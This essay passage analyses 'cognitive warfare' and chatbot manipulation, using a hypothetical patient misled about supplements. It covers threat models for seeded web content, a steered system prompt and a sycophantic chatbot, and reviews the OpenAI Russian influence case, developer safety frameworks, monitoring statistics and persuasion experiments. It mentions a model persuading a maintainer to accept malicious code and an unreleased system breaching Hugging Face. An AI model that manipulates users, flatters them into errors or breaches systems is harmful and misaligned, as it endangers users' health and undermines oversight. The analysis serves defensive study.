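Neither approach helps much with Ana's case. The narrow one excludes all three versions of her story, because a supplement maker is not a state. Without its last phrase, the broad one would include all three, along with every advertisement and school lesson. With that phrase, it excludes the agreeable chatbot, and whether it includes the other two versions depends on whether selling supplements is "strategic". Both approaches classify cases by who acts and who is affected, but Ana's false belief differs from an education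 in how she came to hold it.

Matt Armstrong, in *"Cognitive Warfare" fails the cognitive test*, doubts that the term adds anything to "political warfare", which the American diplomat George Kennan defined in 1948 as the use of all a nation's means short of war to achieve its objectives. Kennan's definition included a purpose, but Hoffman's starting definition referred to gaining an advantage in the cognitive domain, and Armstrong asks what the advantage is for. The same question applies to efforts to make users "cognitively secure".

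### Weapon, target and terrain

Strategists normally distinguish between the means of an action, the place where it happens and its intended effect. In a naval blockade, the ships are the means, the sea is the place, and shortages in the port are the effect. Žilinčík finds that writers on cognitive warfare assign the mind to all three roles. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, for instance, has called the brain "both the target and the weapon" and also described an environment in which forces contend. He accepts only that people can try to affect minds, by presenting them with stimuli from outside and hoping for a favourable result. They cannot use an enemy's mind as a weapon or move forces around inside it.

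A sensible reply is to define cognitive warfare by its effects on thinking instead of by its weapon or terrain. NATO's Chief Scientist partly did this by calling it an "effect dimension" instead of a domain. Some technologies, such as stimulation through neural interfaces, act on the brain more directly, but Žilinčík sets these aside, and confirmed cases of their use as weapons are hard to find.

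The objection needs adjusting for AI because a chatbot is a second processor of information, and people can tamper with it directly. Someone with the right access can rewrite its system prompt, retrain it or plant text for it to read. In the seeded web, the chatbot is first a target and then a means of reaching Ana. These roles are compatible because they come one after the other. Ana's mind, however, can't be reached directly, and a single attack surface covering both needs to reflect that difference.

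### Whether conversation makes influence easier

If outsiders can only supply stimuli, influencing people should be hard. Henning Lahmann, a legal scholar at Leiden University, argues in Verfassungsblog's *European Security and the Threat of 'Cognitive Warfare'* (2024) that Western policymakers picture a disinformation campaign as something like a ballistic missile, which someone launches to cause disruption at the other end. He thinks many reports of Russian success rest on boasts by the people running the campaigns. He presumes that the rumour behind the 2023 bedbug panic in Paris, which some people attributed to Russia, began without Russian help and that Russian operatives exploited it once it was spreading.

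In *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) add that people actively look for information that fits what they already believe, rather than passively receiving it, and that a new claim is likely to influence them only if it fits too. The best reply they consider is the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious danger before it has conclusive proof of harm. They would allow this only if the measures had a basis in law and were strictly proportionate.

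Armies have particular trouble finding out whether their influence operations work. In *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the US Army officer Cole Livieratos considers proposals to measure how long an enemy commander takes to decide. He argues that even an observer in the enemy's command post could not separate the psychological causes of a delay from organisational causes and outside events. He concludes that nobody will ever know precisely how well such operations work, but not that they fail. Congress cut the US military's information operations budget by 74 per cent between 2009 and 2015, partly because it did not consider these operations a proper military role, and Livieratos thinks the lack of measurable results made them easy to cut.

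A chatbot changes several of these conditions. Someone who posts a false article doesn't know who will read it, whereas a chatbot is replying to a particular person who asked a question and is waiting for the answer. If Ana objects that her doctor recommended the tablets, the chatbot can respond to that in its next message. If she mentions feeling tired, it can dwell on that, and if it has a memory, it can return to the subject a week later. The company can also compare thousands of conversations that differ only in the instructions it gave the model, which an army can't do when it tries to influence an enemy commander.

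But the chatbot still has no direct access to Ana's beliefs. It only exchanges words with her, and she might write "you've convinced me" simply to end the conversation. Unless she mentions it, the system has no information about whether she stopped taking her tablets. It also still competes with her doctor, her sister and the leaflet in the box. If people favour claims that fit their existing beliefs, a chatbot should more easily strengthen a belief that Ana half holds than overturn one she holds firmly. Long, personal, two-way contact therefore weakens the objection but does not remove it, and only experiments can show by how much.

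The advantages of conversation go to whoever controls it. In the seeded web, the supplement maker never sees Ana's questions and may not know she exists, whereas the company behind the steered chatbot can see everything she types. The objection that influence is hard therefore still largely holds for the outside attacker described in military doctrine, unless that attacker runs its own chatbot, but it is much weaker for the firm that provides the service.

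But better records will not prevent careless reasoning. *Rethinking Cognition in Cognitive Warfare*, an article in *Security and Defence Quarterly*, describes three common mistakes. Analysts treat a difference between groups as a rule about individuals, write about a plausible mechanism as if someone had observed it, and credit a campaign with any change that happened at the same time. The article recommends writing down the inputs, conditions, supposed pathway, observable results and rival explanations before claiming an effect. For the agreeable chatbot, the input would be repeated agreement and the condition would be Ana's tiredness. The pathway might be her pleasure at feeling understood, and the result would be her growing certainty. One rival explanation is that her friend persuaded her over lunch.

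### From belief to action

Even if a campaign changes people's minds, it may have no practical effect. Žilinčík criticises definitions that assume people will act differently once they think differently. If voters change their opinions but vote as before, the campaign has not disrupted much. Motivation turns thoughts into actions, and he traces it to emotions and basic needs. Armstrong tells of a bombmaker arrested in Kandahar who explained that he was trying to earn enough money to move his family to the United States. Armstrong remarks that America had won the man's heart but had not affected his will in the way it wanted.

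How much this objection matters depends on the act. Bringing down a government requires many people to act together, often at some risk, whereas Ana only has to leave a packet unopened. The gap between belief and behaviour is therefore less reassuring about private decisions on health or money than about politics. Steinhardt's definition of cognitive security covers control over beliefs as well as actions, so on his view a person can be harmed before doing anything. That seems right for someone with a delusion, whose belief may be frightening in itself.

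### Emotion, and subversion as an alternative

Žilinčík also thinks the military literature relies on outdated psychology. It concentrates on errors of reasoning and treats emotion mainly as a weakness that makes people gullible. Affective science, the empirical study of emotion, suggests that particular emotions change thinking in fairly predictable ways. Fear draws attention to danger, makes people more pessimistic and leads them to think harder about the threat. Anger makes them blame others, judge risks more optimistically and think less deeply. Emotions can also hold a society together, and he gives the example of Ukraine, where national pride helped people keep resisting despite their fear.

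He would replace cognitive warfare with subversion, meaning attempts to create or worsen conflicts within a society, and would analyse each attempt by the emotion it relies on. Suppose a hostile state spreads a story that immigrants are poisoning a town's water. An analyst would ask which emotion the story is likely to provoke, then use surveys or social media posts to find out whether residents feel it. If they are afraid, officials might test the water in public. If they have begun to hate their neighbours, the police should prepare for violence. If they are indifferent, officials can focus on something else. Military doctrine gives officials no comparable way to decide which campaigns to ignore.

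Hoffman replies that subversion does not describe attacks on commanders in wartime. He adds that the American military has not traditionally used the term, and that a RAND study almost two decades ago found it vague. A more serious problem is that Žilinčík wants officials to use the analysis to suppress emotions that divide society and cultivate those that unite it. He expects his approach to reduce the risk to free expression, but a government that manages its citizens' anger seems at least as intrusive as one that corrects their factual beliefs, particularly when they are angry with the government.

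Cognitive warfare's attention to emotion is worth keeping for chatbots, but its focus on subversion mostly isn't. Ana is tired of side effects and hopes for an easier treatment, so a sympathetic reply about herbs appeals to that hope. A threat model that listed only her reasoning errors would miss that appeal. Subversion doesn't fit her case, though, because no one is trying to turn her society against itself.

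### A practitioner's second thoughts

In late 2025, Jeremiah Lumbaca, a retired US Army Green Beret who teaches irregular warfare, argued for military investment in cognitive warfare. He explains in *What Teaching Cognitive Warfare Taught Me About Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that questions from special operations forces, staff officers and officials led him to narrow his argument. Specialists in psychological operations told him they had been profiling people and tailoring messages to them for decades.

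Lumbaca answers that AI can tailor thousands of messages at once, and that long exposure can change how people think as well as what they think. He admits that neither claim has been tested in the field. The claim about how people think draws on research showing that repeated stimulation changes the brain. But he now says that using this research to argue that an enemy commander's judgment can be deliberately broken requires "empirically unsustainable assumptions".

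One senior operator raised a problem that troubled Lumbaca more. Even if an army could overload a commander's mind, it could not control whether the commander then froze, handed over to a subordinate with different weaknesses, or escalated the fighting. Lumbaca concludes that the offensive case is "promising but unproven." He considers the defensive case sound because it requires only that adversaries shape the information his side receives and that his side is poorly prepared to resist.

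AI safety is closer to his defensive case. An attacker needs a fairly predictable result, but a harm can be worth preventing even if it is unpredictable and unintended. Some users formed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, which is a good reason to investigate those products even though it would be poor evidence that chatbots could work as a weapon.

### Civilians, and the line between defence and offence

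Pierrick Devidal (2026), a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), objects on humanitarian grounds. The law of armed conflict protects civilians by distinguishing them from legitimate military targets. He argues that cognitive warfare blurs this distinction because it explicitly treats civilians as potential targets and extends military operations to situations short of armed conflict. In one of his examples, an attacker spreads false reports of an imminent attack and uses a sound cannon to panic a crowd of civilians.

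Devidal is also wary of claims to be acting defensively. Most published strategies are framed in terms of resilience or performance, but the same knowledge could easily be used to attack. He denies that the mind is a new domain of warfare, so he thinks the law still applies to all of this. Armies may deceive an enemy, but they must comply with humanitarian law when they do, and human rights law applies in peacetime as well.

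Defenders of the concept reply that attackers have already blurred the line between civilian and military. *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes hybrid operations that cross this line and target individual citizens. The reply is fair as long as the government making it does not claim the right to do the same. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) prefers the term "cognitive security", which shifts attention from the enemy's tactics to Europe's own weaknesses. But a list of those weaknesses would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so the gentler term does not answer Devidal's worry.

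With chatbots, the distinction between victims of a false claim and people who spread it matters more than the one between civilians and soldiers. If Ana tells her friends about the herbs, she is both, and a defender who interprets the situation as an attack may treat her messages as part of it. Lahmann doubts that an automated system could reliably distinguish citizens who share falsehoods for their own reasons from agents of a hostile state.

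A developer has to measure manipulation to prevent it, but a test that scores how well a model manipulates people could also help to train a more manipulative model. Cybersecurity has almost the same problem, since attackers as well as defenders can use a tool that finds flaws. This risk is a good reason to be careful about who has access to such tests, but not much of a reason to do without them.

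### What happens when someone names a threat

Securitisation theory raises a different objection, which can apply even when the threat is real. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the steps. An issue may begin outside politics. It becomes political when governments make decisions and spend money on it in the ordinary way, usually with public argument. Someone with authority, the *securitising actor*, may then declare that it threatens the survival of something people value, the *referent object*. This declaration, the *securitising move*, succeeds if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for emergency measures outside the normal rules.

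Wæver argues in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that calling something a security issue is itself an act, like making a promise. A representative of the state who does so claims a special right to do whatever is necessary, and those in power can exploit this to gain control of an issue. For example, a minister might declare that foreign falsehoods threaten the survival of democracy. If parliament accepts this, it may allow an agency to remove articles without going to court. Wæver therefore rejects the assumption that more security is always better.

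Žilinčík also argues that the logic of war, in which a challenge leads to resistance, escalation and finally victory or defeat, can spread to contests that involve no military force. He would not call such contests wars, but participants who treat them as wars may still cause trouble.

The theory's usual remedy is *desecuritisation*, which means returning an issue to normal political bargaining. For false information, legislators might argue about advertising rules or funding for local news, and the government might sometimes lose. Lahmann wants to abandon the "threat-focused approach" and ask what sort of information ecosystem would help democracy. He thinks the current framing encourages governments to look for solutions in the defence sector and to blame outsiders for a loss of trust that also has domestic causes.

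But normal politics can be too slow, which is why some critics of the theory want governments to securitise climate change. The European Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar appeal in *The battle for the mind*, which describes a "barrage of cognitive warfare" and calls for institutions that can act fast. A new institution with a budget and legal limits would still belong to normal politics, however alarming the case for creating it. In another reply from within security theory, *Securitizing cyberspace* proposes that governments protect people's political judgment instead of drawing borders in cyberspace. Protecting judgment is more appealing than protecting a border, but governments would need some idea of what good judgment is, and citizens may not share it.

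Much of what AI safety researchers ask for is still ordinary politics. For example, legislators can debate and reject the independent evaluations that Steinhardt wants. The theory's steps fit less well when a company does the defending, because a chatbot developer doesn't have to persuade an audience as a minister does. It can decide that a subject is dangerous and change the model's answers to all users overnight.

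Floyd's revision of the theory in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* would cover this. Floyd drops the requirements for an approving audience and an existential threat. Instead, the test is whether the actor, or someone acting on its instructions, changed its behaviour and justified the change by the threat the actor had declared. By that test, a developer who began reading users' conversations to protect their cognitive security would have securitised their beliefs, even if no parliament or user had approved.

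## How threat modelling is applied to AI influence

A developer can start work on cognitive security without reading anyone's conversations, since engineers usually begin with a threat model on paper, like the one for the hospital network. Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot runs on another company's model and can search the web, and a customer, Ana, asks it whether a herbal supplement can replace her blood-pressure tablets.

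### A threat model for one chatbot

The modeller first has to decide what to protect. "Ana's beliefs" is too vague to test. A narrower aim would be that customers who ask about a treatment come away with a roughly accurate idea of its benefits and risks, and can still check it with someone else. This aim leaves out most of the effects influence can have on a person, such as changing her politics or making her fond of the chatbot, which would need separate threat models.

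The next step is to list the possible adversaries. A foreign state might want people to distrust their doctors, and a supplement maker wants sales. The pharmacy chain may earn more from supplements than from generic tablets. The developer wants people to keep using its model. The model is also a possible adversary if it has a goal that depends on what people believe, as in AISI's test where a model tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

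| Possible adversary | Access | What it might do | Where someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state or supplement maker | The public web | Publish false articles for the chatbot to find | Checks on sources |
| Pharmacy chain | System prompt, choice of sources, records of conversations | Tell the chatbot to favour the supplement | The developer's rules for business customers, outside inspection of system prompts |
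| Developer | Training data, user ratings, the model itself | Train the model to keep people talking | Independent tests before release |
| The model | Every word of its replies | Argue selectively for an end of its own | Tests for hidden goals, monitoring by a separate system |

The table has no row for the agreeable chatbot because the modeller started with who would want to mislead Ana, and nobody does. Starting with what could go wrong would probably have revealed the omission. It is easily fixed by adding a row for a model that endorses customers' mistakes, with its training as the cause, but that row is easy to forget, especially under the security framing.

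The modeller then traces the path from an input to a changed belief and an action. In the seeded web example, using invented numbers, the false article turns up in 10 per cent of searches about the supplement, and the chatbot repeats its claim in half of those cases. Of the customers who read the claim, 40 per cent believe it, and half of the believers stop taking their tablets. The chance that a question leads a customer to stop taking her tablets is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Halving any of the four figures halves that chance, so a defender can work on whichever is easiest to change.

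If the pharmacy chain has told the chatbot to make the claim every time, the first two steps drop out and the figure rises to 20 per cent. Checks on sources would then achieve nothing. A reminder to speak to a pharmacist before stopping a prescription would still help, because it acts on the last step, which all the versions share. But the pharmacy chain, a possible attacker, decides whether the reminder appears. Drawing up the table is useful because it reveals this problem, which is a reason to let someone outside the company see the system prompt.

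The arithmetic also makes the defender's job look easier than it is, because it treats each figure as fixed. A supplement maker whose article rarely turns up can write fifty more. Some defences also increase the risk. In *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, the independent researcher Yuksel Aydin calculates the risk left after a defence by multiplying the original risk by one minus the defence's effectiveness. A defence that stops 60 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed leaves 40 per cent of the risk, but effectiveness can also be negative. When Aydin planted false statements in the material that AI models were working from, the defence's median effectiveness was minus 0.32, which raised the risk score from 5.21 to 6.87 out of ten. Instructions to verify claims made no measurable difference to some models and raised the error rate of others by 135 per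 cent.

Those scores give every kind of attack the same impact, so they mostly measure how often attacks succeed and barely measure how much damage they do. They also cover only the chatbot's half of the path. Still, the result is a good reason to test a defence on the particular model that will use it.

### Campaigns as chains of steps

A single false article follows a fairly short path, but a campaign takes months, and the people running it change their methods as they go. In 2011 engineers at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin borrowed the military term *kill chain* to describe how intruders break into computer networks. The term originally meant the steps from finding a target to destroying it. An intruder has to scout the network, build a tool, deliver it and get it running before stealing anything. A defender who recognises an early step can prevent the later ones.

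Ben Nimmo and Eric Hutchins, who then worked at Meta, adapted the idea to online operations in a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their chain has ten phases, though not every operation goes through all of them. Operators acquire assets such as accounts and websites, disguise them, gather information, coordinate and plan, test a platform's defences and evade detection. They may then post to whoever might see it, approach chosen targets, take over other people's accounts, and try to continue after a platform removes them.

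DISARM catalogues the same territory in much finer detail. Security specialists and disinformation researchers began it in 2019 under the name AMITT, copying the layout of ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods kept by the American research organisation MITRE. DISARM divides a campaign into planning, preparation, execution and assessment, and lists tactics and individual techniques under each. Inventing an expert, for example, is a technique for establishing legitimacy. A companion list sets out countermeasures. The main benefit is a shared vocabulary, which helps investigators in different countries work out whether they are looking at similar campaigns.

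These methods suit an operation that OpenAI described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The operators promoted a supposed community of experts called the International Burke Institute, whose website claimed an Israeli address and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Someone had filled the site with other people's work to make it look respectable. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, including one on migration that carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from Russia, where OpenAI does not offer it. They had it write posts and comments in English and told it to remove any sign that the author was Russian.

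The disguise was elaborate but imperfect. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently a product of machine translation, since "svetofor" means "traffic light" in several Slavic languages. OpenAI began with AI-generated social media posts and traced them back to the institute. Thinking in stages encourages this kind of discovery, because a stray comment on Substack means little on its own. OpenAI then banned the accounts, which disrupted one part of the operation, but it had no power over the website or the Telegram channels, and the operators could presumably find another model to write their posts.

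The campaign's typical posts drew few views, though its Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of the third category on a six-point scale of how far operations spread across platforms and audiences. The scale does not measure whether any reader thought better of Russia afterwards.

The operators used ChatGPT to help write material that their targets read elsewhere. DISARM and the kill chain were designed for this kind of operation. They also fit a supplement maker that buys websites, disguises them as health magazines and tests which articles chatbots pick up, although the last step is a chatbot's reply to Ana, which the supplement maker never sees. They fit the pharmacy chain badly because it already has an audience and a trusted name, and it runs the platform, so it has no platform defences to evade. They don't fit the agreeable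 chatbot because there is no operation to divide into stages.

### How developers classify the risk

Large developers also have to decide where manipulation belongs among the dangers they test for before releasing a model. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that Google DeepMind would add a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches such a level when it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions.

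Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) contains the current definition. A model reaches the level when conversations with it could reliably and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in specific high-stakes situations, so that severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. DeepMind has since tested manipulation in experiments with people.

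Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level and runs early-warning tests to see how close a model is to that level. If a model reaches the manipulation level, Google will release it only after a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the precautions have made the risk acceptable. Google also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It sees less need for stronger protection because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That may be true, but securing the weights guards against theft and doesn't help Ana when the chatbot misleading her is the one its owner meant her to use.

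The April version also introduced lower, "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Google set these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment, where a model acts against its operators' wishes, but not for manipulation. The same document classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by "threat actors". That clearly includes a foreign state and might include a pharmacy chain with a dishonest system prompt. A model that manipulated people for its own ends would fall under misalignment instead, where the tracked level depends on the model's stealth and situational awareness. The agreeable chatbot fits neither category. Sycophancy therefore cannot trigger the strictest checks, though Google may still address it through its safety practices for risks outside the framework.

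OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded persuasion from low to critical, where a critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company would now track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as its three tracked categories. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

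There is a reasonable case for the removal. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions from society at large, such as labels showing where content came from, and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside the company told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that relying on terms of service was reasonable. He pointed out that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent danger than help with a chemical weapon. Many people would want a model that can talk a relative out of a conspiracy theory, for example.

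Among the critics, Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to some individuals, such as children or people living under authoritarian governments, even if not to everyone. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk of persuasion while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems approach it.

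In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The requirement assumes that people can notice and correct a slow, reversible harm. Persuasion may be an exception, because the people who would have to correct it could be among those the system has persuaded not to. He thinks this could begin well below the old critical level. He also objected that OpenAI had created a research category for dangers it could not yet measure well, and had left persuasion out of that too.

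His first argument depends on how persuasive models become, and a company could fairly answer that even a widely misled public includes doctors, rivals and journalists who talk to each other. His second argument, that the difficulty of testing persuasion is a reason to keep researching the tests, is harder to answer. OpenAI could have kept measuring persuasion before each release without making the release depend on the score.

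The subject then returned in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code gives particular attention to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, but the final text, published that July, kept the assessment of harmful manipulation compulsory.

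OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy the Code, covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. Ana's situation is closer to the Code's concern with long conversations and undetectable influence than to any of these examples.

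Manipulation is also the only one of the four risks for which OpenAI has no tiers describing what a more or less dangerous model could do. The company says that its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring a model after release often works better than testing it beforehand. This seems right for influence operations, since no laboratory test of ChatGPT would have revealed the International Burke Institute. The argument is much less convincing for a chatbot that agrees too readily, because a tester can pose as a hundred patients with mistaken ideas before release and count how many the model corrects.

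In the document, severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. This criterion fits an explosion or a cyberattack. But if a chatbot persuaded patients in sixty towns to stop taking their medication, as many people could die without anything that looked like an incident.

When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, partly because its models were getting better at hacking and an unreleased OpenAI system had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The changes Axios listed were stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards in development and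 more research into how models reason. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the safety cases it wants before large training runs.

In the autumn, OpenAI still rated its newer models on the three categories of April 2025: cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* appeared in November alongside a report that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity and the high level for the other two. OpenAI has good reason to deal with containment first, because its models have broken into other people's computers, but worries about persuasion have so far had little influence on the rewrite.

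### Measuring effects on people

Developers can't set thresholds for manipulation unless someone measures it. Steinhardt wants independent evaluators to build simulated users, test new models on them, and check the simulations against large studies of real people. Simulations would be quick and cheap enough to repeat for every model, and the human studies would show whether the simulated users behave like real ones. He also wants more openness about what models are rewarded for in training and how they behave in long conversations, and clearer legal liability for harm.

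Yin and Heng, of the Stanford task force, propose four metrics for attacks and defences: conversion, persistence, dependence and provenance. The names suggest what each might measure. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 volunteers to a chatbot instructed to promote a made-up herbal tea as a sleeping aid, and another 1,000 to the same chatbot without the instructions. Afterwards, 300 of the first group and 100 of the second believe the tea helps people sleep. Conversion would be the difference, 200 people or 20 percentage points. If the difference falls to 120 people a month later, 60 per cent of the effect has persisted. Dependence could be how much worse people judge such claims once they lose access to the chatbot. Provenance would concern whether anyone can trace the claim to its source.

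A good teacher would score highly on conversion and persistence, so researchers can't use either measure to identify manipulation unless they also check whether people's beliefs have become more accurate. Dependence is ambiguous too, since Ana depends on her pharmacist for good reasons. Provenance is the most useful of the four measures in her case because it would help an investigator tell a planted article from a line in the system prompt.

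Yin and Heng also treat cognitive security as a problem of *adversarial robustness*. In machine learning, an image classifier is robust if no change to a picture below a certain size can change its answer. The idea doesn't carry over directly to people, because a small change in wording, such as adding "not", can reverse a claim and ought to change their minds. But researchers could keep the evidence the same and vary only the chatbot's manner. If one group reads trial results from a sympathetic chatbot and another reads the same results from a neutral one, any consistent difference in their opinions must come from that manner. Such an effect is fairly close to manipulation, though a friendly explanation may also simply be easier to follow.

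One reader of Steinhardt's proposal objected that simulated users good enough to predict how AI affects people could also be used to work out how to influence people with AI. A firm could generate 10,000 sales pitches overnight, try them on simulated customers and keep the best.

The reply in that discussion was that a large company gains little from a simulator, because it can already experiment on its own users. Independent evaluators have no users, and they need a way to put the same questions to every company's model. This is persuasive for large companies, but a supplement maker or a foreign state has no users to experiment on either, and lack of feedback is one of the main limits on such attackers. A simulator would give them that feedback, so evaluators would do well to keep their simulators private and publish only the results.

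Simulations are also of little use for slow effects, which have to be studied in people over time. Trying to induce delusions in volunteers would be unethical, but researchers can ask people to stop using a product. The economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid a random group of users to stop using Facebook and compared their well-being with that of users who carried on. A similar study of chatbots could detect modest effects on many users but would probably miss severe effects on a few. If one user in 10,000 developed a delusion, a study of 3,000 people would have about a 74 per cent chance of including none.

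### Beliefs have no backups or access rules

After a ransomware attack, the hospital's staff disconnect the infected machines, wipe them and restore the last clean copy of the records. The company behind Ana's chatbot can similarly block the false article, delete the bad instruction or go back to last month's model. None of this changes Ana's belief that herbs can replace her tablets. Someone has to persuade her otherwise, using the same channel, and possibly the same chatbot, that misled her.

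Her earlier beliefs would not be a safe copy to restore anyway, because they may include a mistake that the chatbot corrected in the same conversation, such as thinking that her tablets were safe with any painkiller. Yin and Heng compare practices such as meditation and debate to checksums, short codes that reveal when a file has changed. But a checksum can't distinguish an improvement from a corruption, and a sensible person wants to keep the improvements. More helpfully, they compare a state of mind to a final draft and the process behind it to the document's version history. Ana's conversation log is a partial version history that could show her where the idea about herbs came in, though not what her friend said at lunch.

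Access rules don't transfer either. A hospital can restrict patient records to nurses, and its software can enforce this without judging what anyone does with the records. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* argues that attacks on an AI system's reasoning already escape such controls, because they arrive through legitimate channels as permitted input. Nearly all influence on people arrives that way. A list of approved speakers wouldn't help Ana, because it could include a pharmacist who misleads her and exclude a stranger on a bus who tells her the truth.

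People can write rules for the chatbot itself. A developer can let a pharmacy chain restrict the chatbot to health questions but forbid it to conceal a drug's benefits, and an auditor can read the system prompt to see whether the chain complied. Yin and Heng plan a catalogue of chatbot features that are open to abuse, modelled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public list that numbers known software flaws. This seems a sound use of the analogy, because a company can remove a feature such as an unlabelled paid recommendation.

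### Searching for rare conversations

If monitoring after release is to be the main safeguard, it has to find manipulative conversations among many innocent ones. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is manipulative, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These would be impressive figures for something as hard to define as manipulation.

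In a million conversations, 100 are manipulative, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 flagged conversations, fewer than 1 in 100 is manipulative. Doctors know the problem from screening healthy people for rare diseases, and it follows from Bayes' theorem:

share of flags that are real = (rate × sensitivity) ÷ (rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × false-alarm rate)

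Reducing false alarms would help far more than raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent, which would add only five real cases. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.0095 per cent, or roughly 1 innocent conversation in 10,500. Running a second detector with the same accuracy on only the flagged conversations would reduce the flags to about 190, of which 90 would be real. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to mistake a sympathetic tone for manipulation, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

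The harm done by false alarms depends on what the company does with flagged conversations. If its staff read every one, they read about 10,000 private exchanges to find 95 bad ones. At 100 million conversations a day and five minutes per flagged conversation, the company would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. If the software blocks what it flags, nearly all the people it interrupts are getting ordinary advice, perhaps including a warning not to stop taking their tablets.

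A company might use the flags only to estimate how common manipulation is, subtracting the expected false alarms and reading none of the conversations. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would badly distort the estimate. If the true rate were 1.1 per cent and the company assumed 1 per cent, it would conclude that manipulation was about twelve times as common as it was. The calculation also assumes that someone knows which conversations are manipulative in order to test the detector, and people who disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation will disagree about which conversations qualify.

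A much larger share of the detector's flags are correct when the harm is common. If 1 conversation in 100 contained sycophantic agreement with a mistake, the same detector would flag 19,400 conversations in a million, and 9,500 of those flags would be correct. So the agreeable chatbot may be the easiest of Ana's three cases to detect by monitoring, even though it fits the idea of an attack least well.

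Monitors would catch the rarer cases better by looking beyond single conversations. OpenAI found the Russian operation by connecting accounts, posts and a website, none of which proved much alone. One system prompt may govern a million conversations, and an auditor who reads it doesn't need to run a detector on them. Similarly, when one false article misleads thousands of a chatbot's customers, monitors can look for it in the chatbot's record of the sources it used.

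## Experiments on how far AI changes beliefs

The threat model for the pharmacy chatbot assumed that 40 per cent of customers who read a false claim would believe it, but that figure was invented. Experiments can replace such guesses with measurements. Typically, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have them chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then ask again. The result is an average, so a shift of 10 points might mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved.

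The researchers chose a goal for nearly all of these chatbots, as the company does in Ana's story. The experiments therefore offer much more evidence about a steered chatbot than about one that misleads her by agreeing too readily.

### Supplements, investments and public policy

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt. A second group talked to the same model, which again had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to invent information or deceive. A third group read a set of cards that favoured one side.

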